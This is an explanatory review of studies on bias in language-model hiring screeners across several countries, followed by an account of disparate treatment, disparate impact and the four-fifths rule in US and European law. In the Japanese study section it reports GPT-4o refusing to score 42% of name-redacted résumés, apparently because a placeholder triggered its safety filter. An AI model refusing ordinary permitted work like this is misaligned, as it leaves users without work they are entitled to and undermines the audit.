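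The four models with no significant race gap probably treat these names almost equally, because their 95% intervals all rule out a gap as large as 1 point. But Gao and colleagues took the names from lists made for studies of human employers and don't report checking whether the models recognized them. In a separate check by Keita and colleagues, models identified fewer than half of Black applicants as Black from a name and honorific alone. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, says that studies in this field rarely confirm that their tests can detect bias.

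### Salary estimates

Keita and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral to estimate an annual salary from each application, without giving them a vacancy to fill. The models did this once in the role of a busy recruiter with no bias training and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave higher average estimates for the male versions of the applications. The difference ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the average estimate for the female versions.

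When the models considered the whole application, the senior role significantly narrowed the gap only for GPT-3.5, by $321. Telling models to use only the name, while still showing them the rest of the application, widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role.

Differences between ethnic groups followed no such pattern. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5, 5 for Mistral and none for Llama. Asian applicants tended to get the highest estimates. The lowest tended to go to white and Native American applicants, whom the models often failed to recognize.

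In the main experiment, the descriptions of the applicants changed along with their names, so it was not a pure name test. In one example, Mrs. Emily Walker is "understanding" and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen is "technical" and a "technical lead". An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, whatever their gender.

To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and made four versions of each, pairing both the female and the male name with both descriptions. Comparing a man and a woman with the same description gives the effect of the name, including the honorific and pronouns. Comparing the two descriptions of the same person gives the effect of the wording. The two effects add up to the full difference between the original versions.

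| Model, as recruiter | Effect of male name | Effect of male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (−0.41%) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The wording mattered for every model in both roles. The male name raised estimates from three of the four models in the recruiter role, but only from Llama in the senior role. GPT-4o-mini's estimate in parentheses is not significant, so its salary gap may come entirely from the descriptions. Real résumés may well describe men and women differently, and if so, the combined figure is relevant to employers. However, only the first column measures the effect of the name alone.

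The same models also suggested jobs and wrote short recommendations. Their top suggestion was a managerial job 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for male versions than for female versions. Recommendations used more warm adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, but most of that difference came from words the models had repeated from the résumés.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

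For *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, researchers had six language models generate 35,280 résumés, 60 per model for each of 98 occupations, and then had language models assess applicants. Elass et al. (2024) had preregistered the plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The plan included prompts that described the job-seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

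The models wrote résumés differently for men and women. After the researchers deleted direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Removing the name from such a résumé would therefore not be enough to hide the applicant's gender.

At the screening stage, the average gender gap across all occupations was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that scores in the most segregated occupations differed by about 2.7%. Recommended salaries differed by 1.6% on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. These differences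 are small, but in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first filter.

Asking the models to be neutral barely changed the results, while asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than needed to close the gap. An employer that relies on such instructions to correct bias may therefore change almost nothing or overcorrect.

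Carrasco Farré thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, since a study's average would depend on which occupations it included. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement about gender, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation because other researchers have found an advantage for women across a wide range of jobs. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions, swapping the names between the two résumés. All 22 models chose women more often overall.

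### How much post-training explains

Gaebler and colleagues suspected that post-training caused the small advantages they found for women and minority applicants. Developers use this stage partly to stop models from repeating prejudices in their training text, and they may overcorrect. Gao and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the reversal they found, but neither team tested its explanation.

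Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten pairs of language models. Each pair consisted of a model trained only to predict text and the same model after post-training, both published by the developer. The researchers had each model choose between two applicants with different qualifications, 400 times for each of 177 US occupations, and used regression to separate the effects of qualifications from those of gender, race and disability.

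Post-training increased the advantage for Black applicants from about 2% to 10% and the advantage for women from about 3% to 13% (calculated from the reported changes). It also more than doubled the existing disadvantage for disabled applicants.

This is the best evidence that post-training affects hiring bias, but the fivefold increase overstates how much it changed the models' responses to race and gender in particular. The original models chose almost at random and hardly responded to qualifications either. Post-training made the effects of qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, so the effects of race and gender grew by 10% to 50% relative to those of qualifications. Much of the change may have come from the models learning to do the task.

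Before post-training, the models Wang and colleagues tested already leaned slightly toward Black applicants, and post-training strengthened that preference. These results also don't fit the idea that models learn a preference for white applicants from ordinary text and that post-training then reverses it. Post-training might still have reversed such a preference in GPT-3.5-turbo's successors, but outside researchers can't run the same comparison because OpenAI has not published the versions of those models from before post-training.

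Another limitation is that Wang and colleagues stated each applicant's race, gender and disability status directly instead of signaling them with names. A model may respond more cautiously, or more generously, to the words "Black or African American" than to the name Lakisha. In the PNAS study, stating an applicant's gender and signaling it with a name did not always have the same effect.

The comparison also doesn't identify which part of post-training is responsible. Wang and colleagues looked for clues in the published training data of one model, Olmo 3. Its safety examples that argued for a group's equality covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This might explain why disabled applicants fared worst, but nobody has tested it by retraining the model with more examples that argue for disabled people's equality.

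### Model age, output and context

If age were the main reason for the disagreement, the same old model should give similar results in every study. GPT-3.5 does not:

| Researchers | Output | Result by gender | Result by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Suitability rating | Slightly favored women | Slightly favored non-white applicants |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Higher for women | Lower for Black men |
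| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone screen | Favored men by 1.92 points | Favored white names by 2.12 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | 1.0–1.4% higher for male versions | Varied between groups |

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so the researchers may not have tested identical versions. Even so, findings about GPT-3.5 differ as much as findings about different generations of models. Results from newer models also don't fit a simple explanation based on age, since An and colleagues found their pattern in models from 2024 as well. Gao and colleagues' comparison is still useful because it keeps the task fixed. It shows that gaps differ between models of different ages, but it doesn't show that age or any particular change in training is the cause.

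There is better evidence that the measured bias depends on the type of output requested. When Rozado asked models to rate each résumé separately instead of choosing between two, the advantage for women became negligible. A small preference may be enough to decide between near-identical applicants while hardly affecting their scores.

A salary estimate differs from both because a model can treat it as a prediction of what someone is likely to earn. A model that has learned that women earn less could give them a lower figure without rating them less suitable. This would reconcile Keita and colleagues' results with the advantage for women that Karvonen and Marks found in interview decisions, but it is conjecture. Keita and colleagues note that salary estimates and interview decisions are different outputs, and say they did not test why the results differ.

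GPT-4o-mini favored women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' phone screens but gave male versions higher salaries in Keita and colleagues' main experiment. These results do not conflict, because a male name alone did not raise its salary estimates when the descriptions were the same. DeepSeek's results are harder to reconcile. It favored women in the phone screens, but a male name alone raised its salary estimates in the recruiter role. The two teams may, however, have used different versions of DeepSeek.

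Context has the most direct experimental support of any factor, because Karvonen and Marks changed it while keeping the models and résumés the same. They ruled out the diversity language on Meta's careers page as the explanation for its effect, but didn't find another. Context also can't account for every difference between studies. Gao and colleagues also named a real company in each prompt, but found much smaller gaps. Their prompts didn't describe the company's culture or warn against bias, and they tested mostly different models. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gaps. Testing them would require running the same names and résumés through the same models while changing the context and the output one at a time.

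## Tests with other cultural cues and in other countries

Some employers remove names before screening, but the rest of an application can still reveal an applicant's background. Researchers in Singapore tested how models treat résumés without names. Others have run tests in Japan and India, or changed the dialect of a text instead of the name on it.

### Résumés without names in Singapore

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, signaled ethnicity and gender only through the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies at the end of a résumé. They collected 100 Singapore job descriptions, none of which required a particular language, and had a Gemini model write one résumé for each. Each résumé had small weaknesses, such as a missing secondary skill, so that the extra details could raise or lower its score.

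The researchers then wrote 40 closing sections, five for men and five for women in each of four groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. For example, one Malay man speaks English and Malay, practices the martial art silat and helps with crowd control at Friday prayers. One Chinese man speaks English and Mandarin, leads the hardware team of a robotics club and volunteers to repair electronics. Adding each section to each of the 100 original résumés gave 4,000 variants, in addition to the originals.

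Eighteen models evaluated the résumés in two settings:

- **Head-to-head choice.** The model compared a variant with the original résumé for the same job and picked one or declared a tie. A tie counted as half a win, and each comparison ran in both orders. A model that ignored the closing section would give every group a win rate of 50%.
- **Score, then shortlist.** The model scored all 41 résumés for a job separately, from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the top score for that job. A model that ignored the closing section would score all 41 the same, so every group would reach the top score 100% of the time.

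The models accurately inferred the applicants' intended ethnicity and gender. Tan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong guesses and missed cases. Depending on the model, scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. A group of 32 professionals in Singapore did about as well.

Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for ethnicity was 0.972 when résumés included the full closing section. It was still about 0.97 after the researchers removed the hobbies, volunteering and activities, which left languages as the only cue. It fell to 0.130 when they removed the languages too. A list of languages is therefore enough to reveal ethnicity in Singapore, but the test doesn't show that removing only the languages would hide ethnicity if the résumé still mentioned silat or Friday prayers.

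### Bias or a reward for added content

Every group beat the résumé with no closing section. The win rates below are averages over the 18 models, calculated from Tan and colleagues' results for different kinds of occupation. The last column gives the number of closing sections that mention a position of responsibility, such as team captain or club president.

| Group | Win rate against the original | Sections with a position of responsibility |
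|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 7 of 10 |
| Caucasian | 60% | 3 of 10 |
| Malay | 59% | 0 of 10 |
| Indian | 58% | 1 of 10 |

Win rates differed from 50% mostly because the models favored added content. Indian applicants won 58% of their comparisons, so revealing their background didn't hurt them, but it helped them less than it helped Chinese applicants.

That difference in bonuses is better evidence of bias, but the sections also differ in ways that an employer might care about. The Chinese sections mention leadership roles, such as captain or club president, far more often than the Malay and Indian ones do. Tan and colleagues point out that the order of the groups was the same in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, which makes it unlikely that Chinese applicants' hobbies just suited certain jobs. But leadership experience is an advantage in most jobs, so this check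 can't rule it out as an explanation.

In a smaller experiment that avoids the problem, Tan and colleagues gave four of the models résumés that differed from the original only in a line listing the applicant's languages. The Chinese version had the highest win rate with all four. The gap between the most and least favored groups was 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small and 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini, which gave the Chinese version a win rate of 89% and its least favored group 76%. The number of languages alone doesn't explain the preference, since the Caucasian versions listed three and most Chinese versions listed two.

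This is the study's best evidence that cultural cues affect the result, but it doesn't distinguish a preference for Chinese applicants from an assumption that Mandarin is useful at work. That assumption could be reasonable for some jobs in a country where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese.

The scoring results also need careful interpretation. On average, groups reached the top score about 30% of the time, against an ideal of 100%. But a group can lose the top score by a single point, so the measure depends heavily on how finely a model grades. GPT-5 mini's rate was 6.5% and Mistral Small's was 67%, even though GPT-5 mini had a smaller gap between its best and worst groups.

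The order of the groups was more consistent than the size of the gaps between them. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 out of eight in the head-to-head setting and 2.3 in the scoring setting. Indian applicants came last in the head-to-head setting, and Malay women came last in the scoring setting. The average gap between a model's best and worst groups was only 6 to 7 points in both settings.

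In the Singapore résumés, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models scored résumés separately, unlike in most recent name tests. The two kinds of test use very different cues. The men in the Singapore résumés build computers and repair motorcycles, while the women bake cakes and write about fashion. A model could prefer the men's hobbies for a technical job and still favor a woman's name on an otherwise identical résumé.

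Tan and colleagues also asked the models to explain each decision in two or three sentences before giving it. The average gap between groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head setting and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring setting. But the gap grew in nine of the 18 models in the head-to-head setting and in ten in the scoring setting, and it shrank in the rest. Asking for reasons therefore isn't a dependable way to reduce bias, but there is little evidence that it generally makes bias worse.

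### Japanese résumés and women's names

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for women found in English-language studies also appears in Japan. Women hold only about 11% of managerial positions there, so models that copied local hiring patterns might favor men.

The researchers took 60 real American résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them into the *rirekisho*, Japan's standardized résumé format, in formal Japanese. They put 12 male and 12 female first names on each one, all with the common surname Sato. Five models, prompted in Japanese, scored each applicant from 1 to 10 for two jobs, one on the management track and one traditionally held by women.

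Women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The preference was clearest in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, weaker in DeepSeek-V3, and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. The preference appeared for finance managers and doctors as well as for secretaries and nurses. Women's names also scored 0.14 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, which is surprising because Japan has so few female managers.

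An instruction to ignore the applicant's name and gender hardly helped. The gap fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, but their result agrees with the American evidence that such instructions are unreliable.

They also used software to replace each name with a placeholder. This made the male and female versions of each résumé identical, so the gap almost disappeared. The result confirms that the name caused the original gap, but it doesn't show that removing names would hide gender in real applications, which may contain other clues.

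GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter, so the researchers excluded the model from this part of the analysis. The other models gave different scores to identical text in 17% of comparisons, even at temperature 0. An auditor who tested only one pair of résumés could easily mistake such a difference for bias.

The study is good evidence that the preference for women persists with Japanese prompts and a Japanese format. It is weaker evidence about Japanese applicants, because their careers differ from those on translated American résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues also did not test any models developed in Japan.

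### Caste and surnames in India

Human employers in some Indian industries discriminate by caste, but the evidence on whether language models do is mixed. Three studies used surnames that suggest an applicant's caste, and only one found a clear effect.

In *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, Zaveri and Shah (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to shortlist three of 12 applicants for an engineering job. Four applicants had surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes, the official category that includes Dalits, and four had surnames associated with the Scheduled Tribes, India's indigenous communities. The other four had surnames from the rest of the population. Zaveri and Shah treat this group as dominant by comparison, although it includes the Other Backward Classes. They drew résumés and names at random and repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

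Applicants from the dominant group should have received about a third of the places. GPT-3.5 gave them 84%, and GPT-4 gave them 64%. GPT-3.5 shortlisted about 63% of the applicants with dominant-group surnames and 6% of the others. That gap is far larger than in most American name tests.

Zaveri and Shah then gave the models three résumés of people the company had supposedly hired before, one from each group, to use as a guide. The dominant group's share fell to 43% for GPT-3.5 and 37% for GPT-4. Zaveri and Shah call this training, but it changed only the prompt. The models may have become less biased, or they may have followed the pattern in the examples and picked one person from each group. An employer whose past hires all came from dominant castes could make the bias worse by using them as examples.

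Roy and colleagues ran a different test on four newer models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They used detailed descriptions of 14 jobs in India and tested each résumé under 80 names, some with surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes and some without. They found no significant relationship between the type of surname and an applicant's score or chance of being shortlisted.

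Some individual scores did differ widely. For one software job, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But Nemotron favored the surname from the reserved group on another, giving Sneha Yadav 78 and Sneha Jha 55. Searching the results after a test will always turn up extreme pairs like these, so they are better evidence that scores are unstable than that models discriminate by caste. The surnames may also have been weak cues. Yadav is best known as the name of a large community among the Other Backward Classes, not the Scheduled Castes or Tribes.

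Roy and colleagues tested the effects of qualifications and applicant order in all six of their decision formats, but tested caste in only some of them. When they removed three required qualifications from a résumé, Nemotron gave the applicant a lower score for all 14 jobs but shortlisted the applicant less often for only two. A yes-or-no decision that barely responds to missing qualifications is unlikely to reveal a small effect of a surname, so the absence of a caste gap in the scores is more informative than its absence in the shortlists.

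In comparisons between two applicants, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. DeepSeek and Nemotron picked it less than half the time when it came first. Because order can affect a model's choice, anyone repeating Zaveri and Shah's test should shuffle the 12 applicants.

At least three differences could plausibly explain the conflicting results on caste. Zaveri and Shah tested older models, and GPT-4 was already less biased than GPT-3.5. They also made applicants compete for a few places, so a slight preference could decide who got one. Finally, they described the job only as an engineering role with open-ended requirements, and a model that has few requirements to compare an applicant with may rely on what it associates with the name. Such associations appeared in another of their experiments, where the models made up an occupation and income for a person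 from the name alone and gave lower-paid jobs to people with Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe surnames. Nobody has yet changed these three features one at a time.

### Indian and British interviews

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) compared interview answers from about 100 job-seekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. They recorded the job-seekers answering five general questions, transcribed the recordings with software, and removed names, cities and organizations. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored the transcripts on a five-point scale.

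The Indian transcripts scored lower than the British ones for hireability, overall impression and storytelling. Typical scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian group and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the British group. After the researchers adjusted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability, and the use of hedging and assertive words, the British group still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 points higher for storytelling.

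In a second test, Rao and colleagues put different names into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest the speaker's gender, caste and home region. GPT-4o's scores showed no significant effect of caste or region and only a small effect of gender, which disappeared in a follow-up check.

The two results would both make sense if the models responded to how people answered and not to who they seemed to be. But they don't show that the models were biased against Indian ways of speaking. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university, while half of the British group was 30 or older. Older applicants have more work experience to talk about, which could easily lead to better stories and higher scores. The adjustment for sentence length and similar features doesn't correct for this difference in experience.

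Transcription errors may also have contributed, since the software tends to make more of them with non-Western accents. Rao and colleagues checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors involved names, which they had removed anyway. They acknowledge that subtler errors could still have affected the results.

A better comparison would match the two groups by age and experience and have people in both countries rate the same answers. Auditors could also rewrite each Indian answer in a British style without changing its content, and see whether the score rises.

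The name test has limits. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized caste and region from a name alone. An interview transcript also usually mentions the speaker's name only once or twice in several minutes of speech.

### Dialect

To study dialect, researchers change the wording of a text but keep its meaning. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and judge the speaker. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024, using pairs of tweets in African American English and standard American English. The models linked African American English to more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Larger models and training on human feedback did not solve the problem.

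Later studies of newer models have found the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with yes-or-no questions about the writer of each text. All 19 judged writers of African American English less hireable than writers of the same text in standard English. The gap averaged 30.5 percentage points and was statistically significant in 14 models.

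Törnberg also ran a name test on the same 19 models and got the opposite result. Every model rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 points for Black names and 7.6 points for Arab names. An auditor who changed only names would have concluded that these models favored Black applicants, and would have missed a much larger penalty for a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

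Törnberg's explanation is that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice. People readily see when Lakisha scores lower than Emily, but the link between dialect and race is less obvious. His explanation is plausible, though he didn't test it by changing how a model was trained.

The size of the dialect gap is uncertain because it comes from only 15 short self-introductions, into which Törnberg systematically inserted features such as "ain't" and double negatives. Few applicants would write a cover letter like that, although more might speak that way in a recorded interview. Some of the penalty could also be for informality. But a model that rejects people for informal grammar in a job that doesn't involve writing would still exclude many speakers of the dialect.

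Comparing applicants directly may make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The gaps between dialects were larger when the models saw both tweets together than when they rated each one alone. Telling the models which dialect they were reading made the gaps larger still. Training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same rating shrank some of the gaps, but less consistently when it saw the two side by side. The study didn't involve job applications, but a tool that ranks applicants makes the same kind of comparison.

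Evidence on other dialects is thinner. Kondapally and colleagues cite work by Bui and colleagues in which models described people who wrote in certain German dialects more negatively than those who used standard German. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models on texts about housing. The models used more negative adjectives for writers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, but didn't consistently penalize standard Nigerian English. If hiring tools behave similarly, the accountant from Lagos would be unlikely to lose points for writing in standard Nigerian English, but might lose them for using Pidgin in an interview.

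### What each study kept the same

These studies are hard to compare because some change one word and others change the whole person.

| Study | What differed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | First name | Surname and résumé | Women scored higher |
| Roy and colleagues | First name and surname | Résumé | No overall caste gap |
| Zaveri and Shah | Names, with résumés assigned at random | Number of applicants from each group | Large caste gap |
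| Rao and colleagues, name test | Name | Interview transcript | No lasting gap |
| Tan and colleagues, languages only | List of languages | Rest of the résumé | Chinese version did best |
| Tan and colleagues, full test | Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | Work history and education | Chinese and Caucasian applicants did best |
| Törnberg, dialect test | Dialect | Meaning of the text | Dialect writers less hireable |
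| Rao and colleagues, country comparison | Speakers and their answers | Type of questions and scoring instructions | British group scored higher |

When only a name changes, the cause of a gap is clear, but the test leaves out most of the ways applicants from different cultures differ. Changing hobbies or dialect covers more of those differences but allows other explanations for a gap, such as leadership experience or informality. The comparison of Indian and British interviews is the closest to real hiring but the hardest to interpret, because the answers may have differed in quality.

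### What removing names achieves

If a test shows that a tool reacts to names, removing them is worthwhile. It takes little effort, and in the Japanese study it worked where an instruction to ignore gender had failed. An employer should first check that the tool still processes every application, because GPT-4o often refused.

Removing names doesn't make an application anonymous. The models in Singapore identified ethnicity almost perfectly without names and still treated the groups differently. It also doesn't change an applicant's dialect or interview style. An employer could delete languages and hobbies as well, but the applicant might then lose credit for a useful skill or for running a large volunteer project.

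In some cases, removing names could leave a disadvantaged applicant worse off. Törnberg's models gave a small advantage to Black names and a large penalty to African American English. If both effects apply to the same application, deleting the name removes the advantage and leaves the penalty. Nobody has tested the two together, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason to retest a tool after removing names.

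### Using American tests in other countries

The Japanese study suggests that some American findings also hold in Japan. The models preferred women's names in both countries, perhaps because the same post-training affects a model's behavior in every language. An employer in Tokyo could therefore reasonably use the American studies to decide what to test first.

The categories carry over less well. American tests usually put Chinese, Indian and Malay applicants in a single Asian group. In Singapore, that would combine the group that did best with the two that did worst. Their average win rate would be almost the same as that of white applicants, so the test would find no gap and would miss the differences among the three Asian groups.

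Roy and colleagues' results show that an American test can also find gaps where a local one finds none. Besides the Indian surnames, they tested first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Nemotron, which had shown no overall caste gap, gave significantly different scores in 29 comparisons between these groups. The other three models showed no significant differences. An Indian employer that relied on the American categories would learn about a problem that affects few of its applicants, but nothing about caste.

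Designing a test for a particular place requires knowledge of that place. In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for India that covers 85 castes, religions, regions and tribes, because they considered existing fairness research too focused on the West. Zaveri and Shah used only three broad groups. Tan and colleagues' Indian applicants all speak Tamil, and several volunteer at temples, so the results may not apply to Punjabi Sikhs or Tamil-speaking Muslims.

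### Regions and languages with little evidence

Most of the research on AI screeners uses American groups and applications in English. Outside the United States, the studies described here cover hiring in only a few Asian countries, plus one comparison with British and Irish job-seekers. None tests hiring in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East; the Nigerian dialect study is about housing. Arab applicants appear in the experiments by Keita and colleagues and by Törnberg, but only with American résumés or short English texts. Keita and colleagues note that most studies leave Arab applicants out.

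The gap between research on AI screeners and research on human employers is particularly large in continental Europe, where economists have run more correspondence studies of employers than anywhere else. Auditors could use the names and résumés from those studies to test AI screeners for bias against Turkish applicants in Germany or North African applicants in France.

Language coverage is even narrower. The Japanese study is the only one here that used applications in a language other than English, and those applications were translations. The Singapore and Indian studies used English résumés and interviews, which suit many professional jobs in those countries but not applicants who would write in Malay, Tamil or Hindi. A model may also process some languages less accurately than others. An applicant could then lose points even if her ethnicity had no effect on her score, and a test that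 changed only the name would not detect this.

Researchers have not tested some groups even in the countries they have studied. The Japanese experiment tested only gender, so it provides no evidence about applicants with Korean, Chinese or Brazilian names. The Singapore résumés combine Malay ethnicity with Islam, so researchers cannot tell which one a model reacted to. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified* (2025) lists Appalachian, Southern and immigrant varieties of American English as stigmatized too, but the hiring evidence on dialect comes almost entirely from African American English.

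## Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Laws in the United States, the European Union and Britain prohibit two forms of hiring discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Rejecting an accountant because she is Nigerian is disparate treatment. An employer that rejects everyone with a foreign degree may be liable for disparate impact, even if it never considered where those applicants came from.

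### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The main US law is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The original text did not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. In that state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work well. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

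The finding about intent was controversial. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is now central to the American dispute over disparate impact.

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, which means producing evidence that it measures something the job requires. An accounting firm could show that applicants' scores predict their later performance (criterion validity). It could use a test of typical tasks, such as reconciling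 a set of accounts (content validity). Or it could measure a trait, such as numerical reasoning, after showing that the trait matters for success in the job (construct validity).

An employer that scores résumés with a language model has performance reviews only for the people it hired. It can compare their scores with their later performance, but it can't check directly whether the low-scoring applicants it rejected would have done badly.

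In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon company, most workers on the canning lines were nonwhite, while most workers in other jobs were white. The Court ruled that this comparison was not enough, because plaintiffs have to identify the specific practice that causes a disparity. It also placed the burden of persuasion about business justification on plaintiffs rather than employers. Congress reversed the ruling on the burden of persuasion in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII.

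### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Since 1991, a disparate-impact case has proceeded as follows:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

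Suppose an American company's screening tool gives low scores to foreign degrees, and most of the company's Nigerian-born applicants have one. At the first step, those applicants have to show that they pass less often and that the tool's treatment of degrees, rather than a separate filter for work authorization, is the reason. This could be difficult if the tool produces only an overall score. The 1991 Act lets plaintiffs challenge a whole decision process if they show that its elements can't be separated for analysis. An employer might reply that an auditor can separate them by submitting the same résumé with different degrees.

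At the second step, the company has to justify the low scores. It has a reasonable case if the job involves American tax law, and a weaker one if the job is routine bookkeeping. At the third step, the applicants could propose that the tool accept an official statement that a foreign degree is comparable, but they would have to show that the tool would still select equally good accountants.

A biased screening tool can create liability even if recruiters compensate for it later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a written test at 68% of the rate of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and less than 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed a claim by Black candidates who had failed the test, because Title VII protects individuals and not only groups.

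### How the four-fifths rule works

The Guidelines include a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. Under this four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 (a group's selection rate relative to the highest group's) is a warning sign. Suppose a tool selects 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants:

white selection rate = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

Black selection rate = 180 / 400 = 45%

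impact ratio = 45% / 60% = 0.75

The ratio is below 0.8, and the tool would have had to select 12 more Black applicants to reach it. A z-score then measures whether chance could explain the difference. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, the best estimate of that chance would be 780 / 1,400, or 55.7%. The z-score is the observed difference divided by its standard error:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.557 × 0.443 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) = 0.15 / 0.0294 ≈ 5.1

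American courts have often treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as too large to put down to chance, so 5.1 is strong evidence of a real disparity. With other numbers, the ratio and the z-score can point in opposite directions:

| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 180 of 400 | 0.75 | 5.1 |
| 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
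| 100,000 of 200,000 | 98,000 of 200,000 | 0.98 | 6.3 |

With 20 applicants in each group, selecting one more person from group B would raise the ratio to 0.83. With 200,000 in each group, the tool easily passes the four-fifths rule but selects 2,000 fewer people from group B than from group A. The Guidelines make some allowance for sample size. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

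### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European and British lawyers call disparate treatment "direct discrimination", and their concept of "indirect discrimination" is close to disparate impact. Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans both, as do the laws EU member states have passed under directives on race, sex, religion and other characteristics.

Under the EU's race directive, direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical applicant, like the one a name test creates. An employer generally can't justify direct race discrimination, with narrow exceptions for jobs that genuinely require a particular background.

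Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This test combines the second and third American steps, because a court will ask the employer why a less harmful rule would not have worked. Neither EU nor British law has a general threshold like the four-fifths rule.

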